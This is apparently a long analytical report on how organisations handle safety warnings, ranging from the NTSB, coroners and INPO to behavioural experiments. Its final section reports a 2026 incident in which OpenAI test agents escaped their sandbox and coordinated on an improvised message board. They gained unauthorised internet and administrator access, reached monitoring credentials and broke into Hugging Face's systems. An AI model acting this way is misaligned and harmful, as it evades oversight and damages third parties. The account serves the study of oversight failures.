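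Congress has no such deadline. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 277 open recommendations to lawmakers, and members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of them.

The GAO also estimates what its work achieves, which is more informative than a count of replies. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026 puts the financial benefits at $62.5 billion. Most of the underlying estimates come from outside the GAO, which makes the total more credible, but deciding how much credit the GAO deserves takes judgement. In 2025, for example, it claimed about $1 billion because Congress funded one frigate fewer than the Navy had requested.

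### Act or explain

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 crisis to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings and recommendations to governments, central banks and supervisors, but it cannot make them comply. Recipients must "act or explain", which means reporting what they have done or justifying their inaction. Assessors then grade each recipient from fully compliant to non-compliant, and a recipient that has not acted can still earn a good grade if they judge its explanation sufficient.

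The process is slow. In December 2019 the ESRB published a recommendation on how supervisors should exchange information about the branches of foreign banks. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) covers what recipients had done by the end of 2023. Recipients had until June 2025 to submit their forms, and the report came out in January 2026, more than six years after the recommendation. That delay may be acceptable for information sharing, but subprime lending grew from a niche into a crisis in less time.

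Another weakness is that the assessors come largely from the ESRB's member institutions, which include the central banks and supervisors that receive its recommendations. They know the subject well, but they are grading colleagues who will later grade them.

### The letter after Lakanal House

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to anyone with the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply with a plan and a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. The law sets no penalty for failing to reply, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the recipient carries out the plan.

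In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, France and colleagues (2023) examined 704 of these reports from 2013 to 2022. About half of the 1,245 replies they looked for were missing from the website where the judiciary publishes them. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never published, so the response rate is probably higher, but an unpublished reply is of little use to another hospital with the same problem. The Chief Coroner has since begun naming recipients who miss the deadline.

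The best-known coroner's letter got a prompt reply. On 3 July 2009 a fire spread through Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, and killed six people, three of them children. After the inquest, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, on 28 March 2013 under an earlier version of the same rule. She asked him to review Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings, so that builders could understand what it required of outside walls, and to encourage landlords to consider fitting sprinklers in existing towers.

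Pickles answered on 20 May, three days before the deadline. He wrote that his department was commissioning research and expected to publish new guidance in 2016/17. The department had not published it by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the department had not treated the coroner's recommendation with any urgency. Officials had not clearly explained to Pickles what he had to do to comply with it. The department was defensive and dismissive towards a group of MPs who kept asking about the review. The government was keen to cut regulation, and the Inquiry concluded that "matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". The department also never published the result of a 2001 test in which panels of the type later used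 at Grenfell burned violently.

Kirkham's letter does well on most of the seven questions. It reached the minister responsible for the guidance, asked for a specific change and obliged him to answer, and no earlier false alarm had undermined it. But it set no date for the change, and the cost would have fallen on builders and landlords to whom the government had promised less regulation. The minister's duty to respond ended once he replied, and Kirkham had no higher authority to turn to when the work was delayed.

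Keeping the promise might not have saved Grenfell. Contractors put up the cladding in 2015 and 2016, before or just as the new guidance was due. The Inquiry also found that manufacturers misled the market about their products and that the architects and contractors failed to check those products, so clearer guidance could have gone unread. A review that started in 2013 and finished within a year would have had a much better chance. The Inquiry recommended that the law require the government to keep a public record of recommendations from coroners, inquiries and parliamentary committees, with the steps taken on each and the reasons for rejecting any.

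### What the rates leave out

| Body | Duty to respond | Who judges the result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transportation Department, within 90 days | NTSB | 82% of all recommendations since 1967 closed as acceptable |
| GAO | Federal agencies, within 180 days | GAO | 77% implemented after five years (fiscal 2025) |
| ESRB | Recipients must act or explain | Assessors from its member institutions | A separate grade for each recipient |
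| Coroners | Recipients, within 56 days | Nobody | About half of expected replies published (deaths involving medicines) |

The NTSB and the GAO grade how other organisations respond to their recommendations. A high success rate makes the agencies look persuasive, and both report theirs to Congress when they account for their budgets. Neither seems to inflate its rate, since the NTSB publishes the reasons for its grades and the GAO admits missing its target. A body whose survival depended on the rate would be more tempted to grade generously.

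An investigator can also raise the rate by making less demanding recommendations. Suppose a body makes 90 recommendations for new guidance and 10 for expensive equipment. If recipients carry out 82 of the guidance recommendations and none of the equipment ones, the rate is 82%. A body whose recipients carried out every important recommendation could have the same rate. Separate rates for guidance, equipment and legislation would help distinguish these cases.

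Some refusals are defensible. For decades the NTSB urged the FAA to require a separate seat and restraint for children under two, who may fly on a parent's lap. The FAA declined in 2005, arguing that some families would drive instead of buying another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous. Newman, Johnston and Grossman had estimated in a 2003 study that the requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in American air crashes, and that it would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving. Whether that many would have switched is debatable, but the FAA gave a reason that others could check, as the law intends.

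The rates can understate influence too. In 2025 the NTSB counted 356 "safety actions", which are changes that organisations made after its investigators became involved, often without a formal recommendation. Boston's transit agency, for example, began fitting cameras to all its streetcars about six months after a derailment. Investigators could not establish why the driver had passed a red signal and broken the speed limit.

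The largest omission is what happens before an investigator writes a recommendation. In October 1974 the crew of the United flight near Dulles had a near miss, which no accident investigator would ordinarily have looked at. Unlike accident investigators, bodies that collect reports of such events must first find the important ones.

### NASA's reporting system

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, after the crash of TWA flight 514, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and the FAA has paid for the system ever since. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and proposals for reporting AI incidents often use it as a model.

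A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened, with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. At least two analysts, usually experienced pilots or controllers, read the report within a few days. They pick out urgent hazards, match reports of the same event, and may telephone the reporter for details. Staff then date-stamp the strip and send it back, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. They add a selection of reports to a public database after removing identifying details.

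If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever could remove it, such as the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport. They also publish a monthly newsletter for pilots. With this system in place, United's 1974 warning could have reached people outside the company through both the alerts and the newsletter.

The stamped strip also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years, so reckless pilots can't avoid penalties just by filing a report.

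NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and the recipient does not have to reply. Reporting is voluntary, so the database also cannot show how common a problem is. A hundred reports about one airport may mean that the airport is dangerous or that its pilots are conscientious about reporting.

Radar and other automatic records fill part of that gap, but somebody still has to act on them. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB examined the FAA's data for the Washington airport from October 2021 to December 2024. It counted 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data all along. Thirteen a day may have looked normal for a crowded airport, much as damaged seals came to look normal at NASA.

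### Two answers to Three Mile Island

Before 1979 nobody in the American nuclear industry had the job of comparing faults across plants, and Bert Dunn's memo about the emergency pumps went astray inside one company. In response to the accident at Three Mile Island, the government and the industry each set up a new body.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, who had spotted the problem with the pressuriser gauge before the accident. The office was separate from the staff who approved reactors, so it could question their decisions. From 1984, plants had to send the NRC a written report within 30 days of certain faults, and the office's engineers looked for patterns in these reports.

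One of the office's early cases began in June 1980, when operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tried to shut down a reactor and 76 of its 185 control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, failed to go in fully. The operators took about 15 minutes to get them all in. Within five weeks Michelson's office had published an analysis that traced the fault to water trapped in a part of the system that should have been empty. The office could only recommend changes, but it was part of the NRC, which had the power to require them. The NRC ordered checks at similar reactors and later required design changes.

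The NRC abolished the office in 1999 and divided its work among other departments. Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose stuck valve had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only an inner lining about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water. An NRC task force concluded that the agency and the industry had failed to follow up what they knew about such leaks at other plants. The corrosion had probably begun several years before it was found, while the office still existed, so the closure may not explain the failure.

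The electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Like the other bodies, it collects reports of faults, but it does more to check whether plants act on them. Its engineers screen the reports, write up the serious ones and tell every plant what to change. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching people work and checking whether the plant has made those changes. INPO then grades the plant.

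*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the grades put pressure on plants. The title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant. Chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considered the grades when it set premiums. An executive could ignore a letter from an engineer more easily than a room full of competitors whose businesses depended on the safety of his plant.

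Even so, INPO's criticism sometimes had little effect without the regulator's power to close plants. According to Rees, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors over its recovery plans, and its top executives left in 1988.

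The typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable measure of how well a plant runs, but INPO can't take all the credit for the decline, because the NRC also tightened its rules, companies improved their training, and every shutdown cost money. INPO missed the hole at Davis-Besse, and because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential, outsiders cannot calculate how often plants follow its recommendations.

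### Two million reports a year

In 2000 an expert group led by England's chief medical officer recommended that the National Health Service (NHS) learn from its mistakes as airlines did. The National Patient Safety Agency followed in 2001, and its National Reporting and Learning System began collecting reports in 2003. A nurse who gave the wrong dose, for example, would report it on the hospital's own system. The hospital sent a copy, without the names of staff or patients, to the national database, and national staff could issue safety alerts to every hospital.

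By the late 2010s hospitals and other services were sending about two million reports a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take some 330,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time analysts. Clinicians at the centre concentrated on reports of death or severe harm, about one in 200 of the total. This was a sensible way to ration their time, but it left out near misses, which often reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

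In *The problem with incident reporting*, the safety researcher Carl Macrae (2016), who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that the NHS had copied the most visible part of the aviation system, the collection of reports, and neglected what happened afterwards. Airline investigators look for the few reports that reveal something new, find out why it happened, and follow the problem across departments until somebody fixes it. In health care, managers encouraged staff to report everything, and some treated the number of reports as a measure of safety, although a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

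Macrae's diagnosis fits the numbers, but the comparison with aviation makes aviation look a little better than it is. NASA's system also receives far more reports than it can analyse in depth, and the figures from Washington show that a recorded aviation hazard can go unaddressed for years. Hospitals also treat thousands of conditions in patients who are already ill, so it is harder than in an airline to tell a mistake from bad luck, and a fix that works on one ward may not suit the next.

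The government abolished the safety agency in 2012 and moved the database to other parts of the NHS, which had replaced that database with a new one by 2024. More importantly, England created a separate branch in 2017 to investigate a small number of serious problems in depth, as Macrae and others had urged. The branch has been an independent body since 2023, and organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing by a deadline.

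### What follow-up requires

| | NASA's system | NRC's analysis office | INPO | NHS system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the enforcer | High: NASA cannot punish pilots | Partial: inside the regulator, but apart from licensing | High: the industry owns it | Partial: reports passed through the reporter's employer |
| Protection of reporters | Names removed, limited immunity | Little: companies had to report | Plant evaluations kept confidential | Names removed nationally, but the employer might know them |
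| Staff for analysis | At least two experts read each report | Engineers reviewed plants' reports | Engineers, plus visiting teams | Clinicians read the most serious reports |
| Power to follow up | None: alerts only | Could advise an agency that gave orders | Return visits, grades and pressure from other companies | Alerts, with limited checks on whether hospitals had complied |

Independence and protection mostly affect how many reports arrive. In 1975 pilots distrusted the FAA's reporting programme but accepted much the same one under NASA, which is good evidence for this. But compulsory reporting also worked for the NRC, because a reactor fault leaves records that an inspector can find. A pilot who descends too early in cloud and lands safely may be the only person who knows, so a legal duty to report would achieve little without trust.

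Staff and follow-up affect what happens to the reports. INPO did the most of the four, and was the only one that routinely sent people back to every site to check whether the change had happened. These visits are expensive, but the United States had roughly a hundred reactors, and each owner could afford them and feared the effects of an accident at another's plant. England, by contrast, has thousands of hospitals, clinics and general practices, and a mistake in one doesn't threaten to close the others.

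One body can't easily be both trusted and powerful, because people will soon confess less to a body that starts issuing penalties. American aviation therefore divides the work: NASA takes the reports, the NTSB investigates and makes recommendations, and the FAA gives the orders. This protects the people who report, but it also separates those who know about a hazard from those who can remove it. The 90-day rule requires a response to the NTSB's recommendations, but no such rule covers NASA's alerts, even though NASA's analysts may write them before anyone has died.

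## What experiments and field studies show

The NTSB and the GAO don't randomly vary how they issue safety recommendations, so their records can't show whether a clearer letter or a firmer deadline would have changed the reply. Experimenters can change one thing and keep the rest the same. They can't stage real disasters, but they have tested parts of the process, including how people react to a near miss, what a government does with evidence it asked for, and how a committee handles a fact that only one member knows.

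### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story. Depending on the version they read, the manager's mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, while the manager whose mission failed got clearly different ratings. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a near miss.

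In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios and had little to lose. Still, some of the ratings came from people who worked on NASA projects, which weakens the usual objection that students don't behave like professionals.

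A near miss should often have the opposite effect. Suppose debris hits a spacecraft on either 5% or 40% of flights, engineers think the two figures equally likely, and half of all hits destroy the craft. The chance of losing the craft on the next flight is then about 11%. After a flight with no hit, that estimate should fall to about 9%. After a hit that the craft survives by luck, it should rise to about 18%, because a hit is much more likely if the higher figure is right. Engineers who treat the two flights alike would miss that the estimated risk is twice as high after the hit. Some reassurance is reasonable if the craft survived because a back-up worked as designed, but people inside a project can easily mistake luck for a working back-up.

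Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened, but more precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened.

Airlines seem to make the same distinction. Georgetown University describes a study of airline safety records by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. It found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger. The United flight near Dulles in 1974 was a near miss of the second kind.

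Leaders may be able to change what their staff notice. Madsen and his colleagues also studied faults on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to the engineering magazine Design World, NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. But leaders may talk about safety most after something has gone wrong, when engineers would be more alert anyway.

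### False alarms

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter because of them. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for other differences between the storms and the places they struck. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

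Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Distrust may explain their result, but another possible explanation is that storms in some areas are hard to read on radar, which could produce both more false alarms and worse warnings of real tornadoes.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with each county's record of warnings and false alarms. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more of the false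 ones.

A high false alarm ratio is unlikely to make people complacent if they don't know it is high. But the survey has its own weakness, since people may tell a researcher that they take shelter and then go outside to look. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, though they are less useful for identifying the cause. The effect of false alarms on the public is therefore uncertain, and probably smaller than forecasters once feared.

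Forecasters have acted on the worry about false alarms anyway. By 2017 they had raised the threshold for issuing a warning, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

Whether the higher threshold saves lives depends on how many more people respond to warnings. Suppose forecasters now warn of 70 tornadoes in every 100, with 210 false alarms, and half the people at risk take shelter when warned. That protects 35% of those in danger. If a higher threshold caught only 60 tornadoes, with 90 false alarms, more than 58% of people would have to take shelter when warned to protect more than 35%. The false-alarm ratio would fall from 75% to 60%, and nobody knows whether that would persuade another 8% of the public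 to take shelter.

Unlike residents under a tornado warning, officials who receive technical warnings hear from a few senders whom they know by name. A homeowner who spends twenty minutes in the basement for nothing loses very little, but a false alarm may damage an official's career, as happened to David Sencer after the swine flu campaign of 1976.

### Thirty cities and their own evidence

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what American cities did with findings they had helped to produce. Between 2015 and 2019, 67 departments in 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, then counted who paid within three months.

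When the researchers contacted the departments from March 2021 onwards, only 20 of the 73 trials (27%) had led the city to use a tested message again. Adoption should have been easy, because the evidence came from the city itself, the changes cost little, and the staff who would have to keep using the new wording had helped to design it. The staff also understood the results. Of the 15 who mentioned the findings to the researchers years later, 14 remembered them correctly.

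The strength of the evidence made little difference overall. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the others. They adopted 67% of the messages that modified a letter or email they already sent, but only 12% of those written specially for the trial. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar organisations, to predict the results. These forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points between the two types of message, but it was 55.

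The published percentages also imply how the two factors combined:

| | Significant benefit in the trial | Weaker or no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City changed a message it already sent | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| City wrote a new message for the trial | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

Evidence seemed to matter when the city already had a letter to change. The difference between 9 out of 10 and 5 out of 11 would arise by luck only about 4% of the time, though 21 trials are too few to be sure. Cities dropped 22 of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked, and sent nothing in their place.

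DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Changing an existing letter takes one decision because sending it is already part of somebody's job, while a new letter needs somebody to take on that work. Postage does not explain the gap, which was just as wide for emails and texts as for letters. Nor does the possibility that well-run cities had more existing letters, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city.

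The researchers then surveyed staff about 25 of the trials that had worked but had not led to adoption, along with 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders lowest. People may not know their own reasons, and it is comfortable to blame a superior, but their answer is consistent with what the cities did.

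The researchers did not randomly assign which departments already had a letter, so some unmeasured difference between departments could explain part of the gap. The 27% also leaves out wider influence, since about a fifth of the trials led a city to use similar wording elsewhere or to run its own experiments. Even so, the cities gained an average of only 0.9 percentage points in whatever each trial measured, such as the share of people paying a fine. They would have gained 2.7 if they had kept every message that worked.

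Other organisations have had both higher and lower success rates. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 projects funded by the US government's foreign aid agency, 24% of which reached more than a million people. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper. China's government rolled out 54% of 633 policy experiments nationally.

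### Mayors who heard the evidence

Staff in the American cities knew what had worked. Ignorance may be a bigger obstacle elsewhere, and Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in Brazil in *How Research Affects Policy*. They worked with 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília in 2016, and randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on trials showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

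The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later. Of the municipalities that got no invitation, 32% were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited mayors stayed away, the invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points, or one extra municipality for roughly every 26 mayors invited. That is still a large effect for a short talk and a printed summary.

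In a separate experiment, 764 officials, mainly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their own area. The researchers gave them lottery tickets for a chance to win a trip to the United States, which they could trade for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most of those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved further when the study was large, but about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

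Hjort and colleagues point out that a bare recommendation to send the letters might have worked as well as the evidence did. The invitation also came through the mayors' national association, which they trusted. And a reminder letter is close to an ideal proposal for a politician because it is simple, costs little and brings in money. Like Statement 106, the accounting rule on retiree health care, the recommendation asked recipients to do something they could gain from. A mayor who learned that a dam needed expensive repairs would have a harder choice.

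The Brazilian results may also support the argument about routine. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them, the session seemed to have influenced municipalities more if they already sent reminders, although the researchers acknowledge that a different statistical model could explain the figures.

### The fact that only one person knows

A mayor can decide to send a letter alone, but a committee often has to judge a technical warning. Members with different expertise should in principle make a better decision together than any of them would separately. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how this can fail. They asked 228 students to read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, choose a favourite, and then agree on one in groups of four. Candidate A had the best record. In some groups everyone read everything,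 while in others each member read only part:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| What each member read in one split version | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

The four members of each group with split information together had the full record, and the researchers had told them that other members might have information they lacked. If each member had listed what they had read, Candidate A's advantage would have been clear. Among groups whose members had all read the full record, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with split information.

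Discussion made the problem worse. Among students who had read the version in the table, 61% preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Students in the split groups also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had read those points at the start. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, no candidate had started with more supporters than the winner. Seven of the groups with split information chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

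Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member of a four-person group has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four has an 80% chance of coming up (1 − (2/3)⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 33% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Disagreement about what makes a good president may explain some of the students' choices, since a third of those who had read everything preferred B or C before the discussion. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good choices. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time. A review of 65 such experiments, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found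 that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split.

One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the facts each member holds point more strongly to the wrong option, which is when groups most need help.

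### From tax letters to rare disasters

The near-miss experiments match the case histories well. Pilots, controllers and shuttle managers all took comfort from events that should have worried them. But the shuttle managers also revised the amount of damage they would accept, in calculations and formal reviews, so telling them about the psychology of near misses probably wouldn't have been enough to stop them.

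The city trials help to explain why the search for crumbling concrete in English schools was slow. The education department's existing building survey could not find hidden planks, so somebody had to produce a new questionnaire. But having an existing document to change is not enough on its own. The FAA already had a controllers' manual it could amend, and TWA's 1970 warning still changed little.

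The group experiments fit Three Mile Island better than Challenger. Bert Dunn, Carlyle Michelson and James Creswell each held part of the evidence about the reactors, although they worked for different organisations and never sat on a committee together. On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers shared what they knew, and a devil's advocate would have added little because Roger Boisjoly was already arguing against the launch.

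False alarms get more emphasis in histories of ignored warnings than in field studies. Officials who ignored a warning often mention earlier ones that came to nothing, and some of them surely did ignore it for that reason. But an earlier false alarm is also a convenient excuse, and historians have no comparison group of similar officials who hadn't experienced one.

The largest difference is that the cities and mayors were considering cheap changes that almost nobody opposed, whereas the lenders who received the FASB's 2005 note would have had to give up profits. If cities dropped 22 of 23 new messages that worked and cost almost nothing, a warning that demands a costly new activity should do even worse. But a warning that people will die gets more attention than a better-worded parking letter, so the 27% adoption rate is a poor guide to how often officials will act on such a warning.

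Evidence about rare disasters is also weaker than evidence about letters, because nobody can count the disasters prevented by a new rule about reactor pumps the way a city can count payments after three months. Reinforcing an existing routine may therefore matter even more for safety, because a new precaution has no visible success to keep it going.

DellaVigna and colleagues compare 11 studies of how organisations respond to evidence, including their own and the Brazilian one. All concern changes that might bring a benefit, and none tests how officials respond to a warning of danger. One measured whether training 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan about AI affected their support for using it in policy, but not how they would respond to a warning about it.

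Safety bodies could run the missing experiment on whether asking for a reply by a deadline gets more warnings acted on. The NTSB makes about 80 recommendations a year to companies, states and others who have no legal duty to answer. It could ask a random half of these recipients to reply by a set date and give reasons for any refusal. If 60% of recipients acted without this request and 80% acted with it, a trial of about 160 recommendations, or two years' worth, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

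## Missed signals inside an AI company: OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident

No experiment has tested how an AI company treats warnings about its own models, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough dates to trace several such warnings through the summer of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered other companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

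The models were running as agents, meaning they could take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Most were working through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had left off safeguards it applies to its products so the test would measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

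### Eight weeks of signals

The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and the longer technical report released with it.

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
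| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal server failed, and responders found that it had an unauthorised administrator | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
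| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access on the 8th and were inside Hugging Face's systems from the 11th, apparently without anyone at OpenAI noticing | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
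| 20–21 July | Investigators found credentials that Hugging Face had also identified as stolen | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test and then told the public |

People at OpenAI discovered the message board at least twice before the break-in. According to the blog post, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had found it on 27 June, only eight days earlier. The post's timeline of 16 events has no entry for that date, and readers can learn only from the technical report that staff investigated and let the run continue.

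The late-May observation seems to have been lost even earlier. The team may have written nothing down, in which case there was no warning to ignore, or it may have told the wrong people, colleagues who had no part in security. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

Bert Dunn's memo got lost in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident. But Dunn's company had 13 months to act, while OpenAI had weeks, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI in May had proposed a fix as exact as his.

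On 5 July, OpenAI's responders closed the way in, changed the locks and reported the weakness to the software's maker, roughly as a security team would after a burglary. This works well against an outsider, who may give up and try another company. But OpenAI then restarted similar tests with models that had already shown they would look for a way out, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

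The models also had a reason to keep looking. According to the blog post, ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had the scores before July, but unsolved tasks don't look like a hazard to people who don't know what the models do when they are stuck.

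### Two alerts, 22 days apart

OpenAI's security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July. Responders traced both to ExploitGym runs, but only the second alert led them to stop the tests.

The second alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. The responders had also already been through the server compromise of 5 July. Hugging Face's announcement probably did not decide how they responded, since OpenAI says it had no indication on 19 July that the two events were connected.

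The June decision was more understandable at the time than it looks now. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a security tool monitoring the test will sometimes report an apparent attack. It is natural, and usually correct, to attribute such an alert to the test. But the responders had also found agents using a message board and moving around the network, which the test did not require. Even without knowing what came next, they should have raised their estimate of the danger.

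We can roughly estimate how likely a break-in had to be to justify a pause. Suppose pausing the tests on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI by a week and would certainly have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. A month later, according to Sabin, some work was still held up and OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra. Counting only a month of delay for OpenAI and nothing for Hugging Face, the pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above about one in four. Including Hugging Face's losses and OpenAI's legal troubles would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot.

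Staff on call in June had no way of knowing those costs, and a week's pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what the agents were doing. A much less disruptive option was to let the run continue for a day while they told the people responsible for the models' behaviour about the message board. Those people could then have asked whether anyone else had seen it and learned that the May team had.

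### Emails to executives

The signals in May and June came from tests already under way, but two employees had complained earlier about how OpenAI ran its tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. According to the report, the two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

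The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence of what the employees wrote. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker because it rests on the word of the people who complained. If they are right, the executives answered the warning but ignored it, and the tests went on as before. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, concluded that management should be replaced.

The emails identified a weakness in the company's precautions but, at least in the published passage, did not predict that models would break into another company. They were therefore less prophetic than the headlines suggest, but the closer monitoring their writers wanted was also easier to provide. To find out how well a model can attack software, testers have to remove the filters that would stop it attacking, but they can still watch what it does. Closer monitoring would have required money and perhaps time,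 but it need not have spoiled the results.

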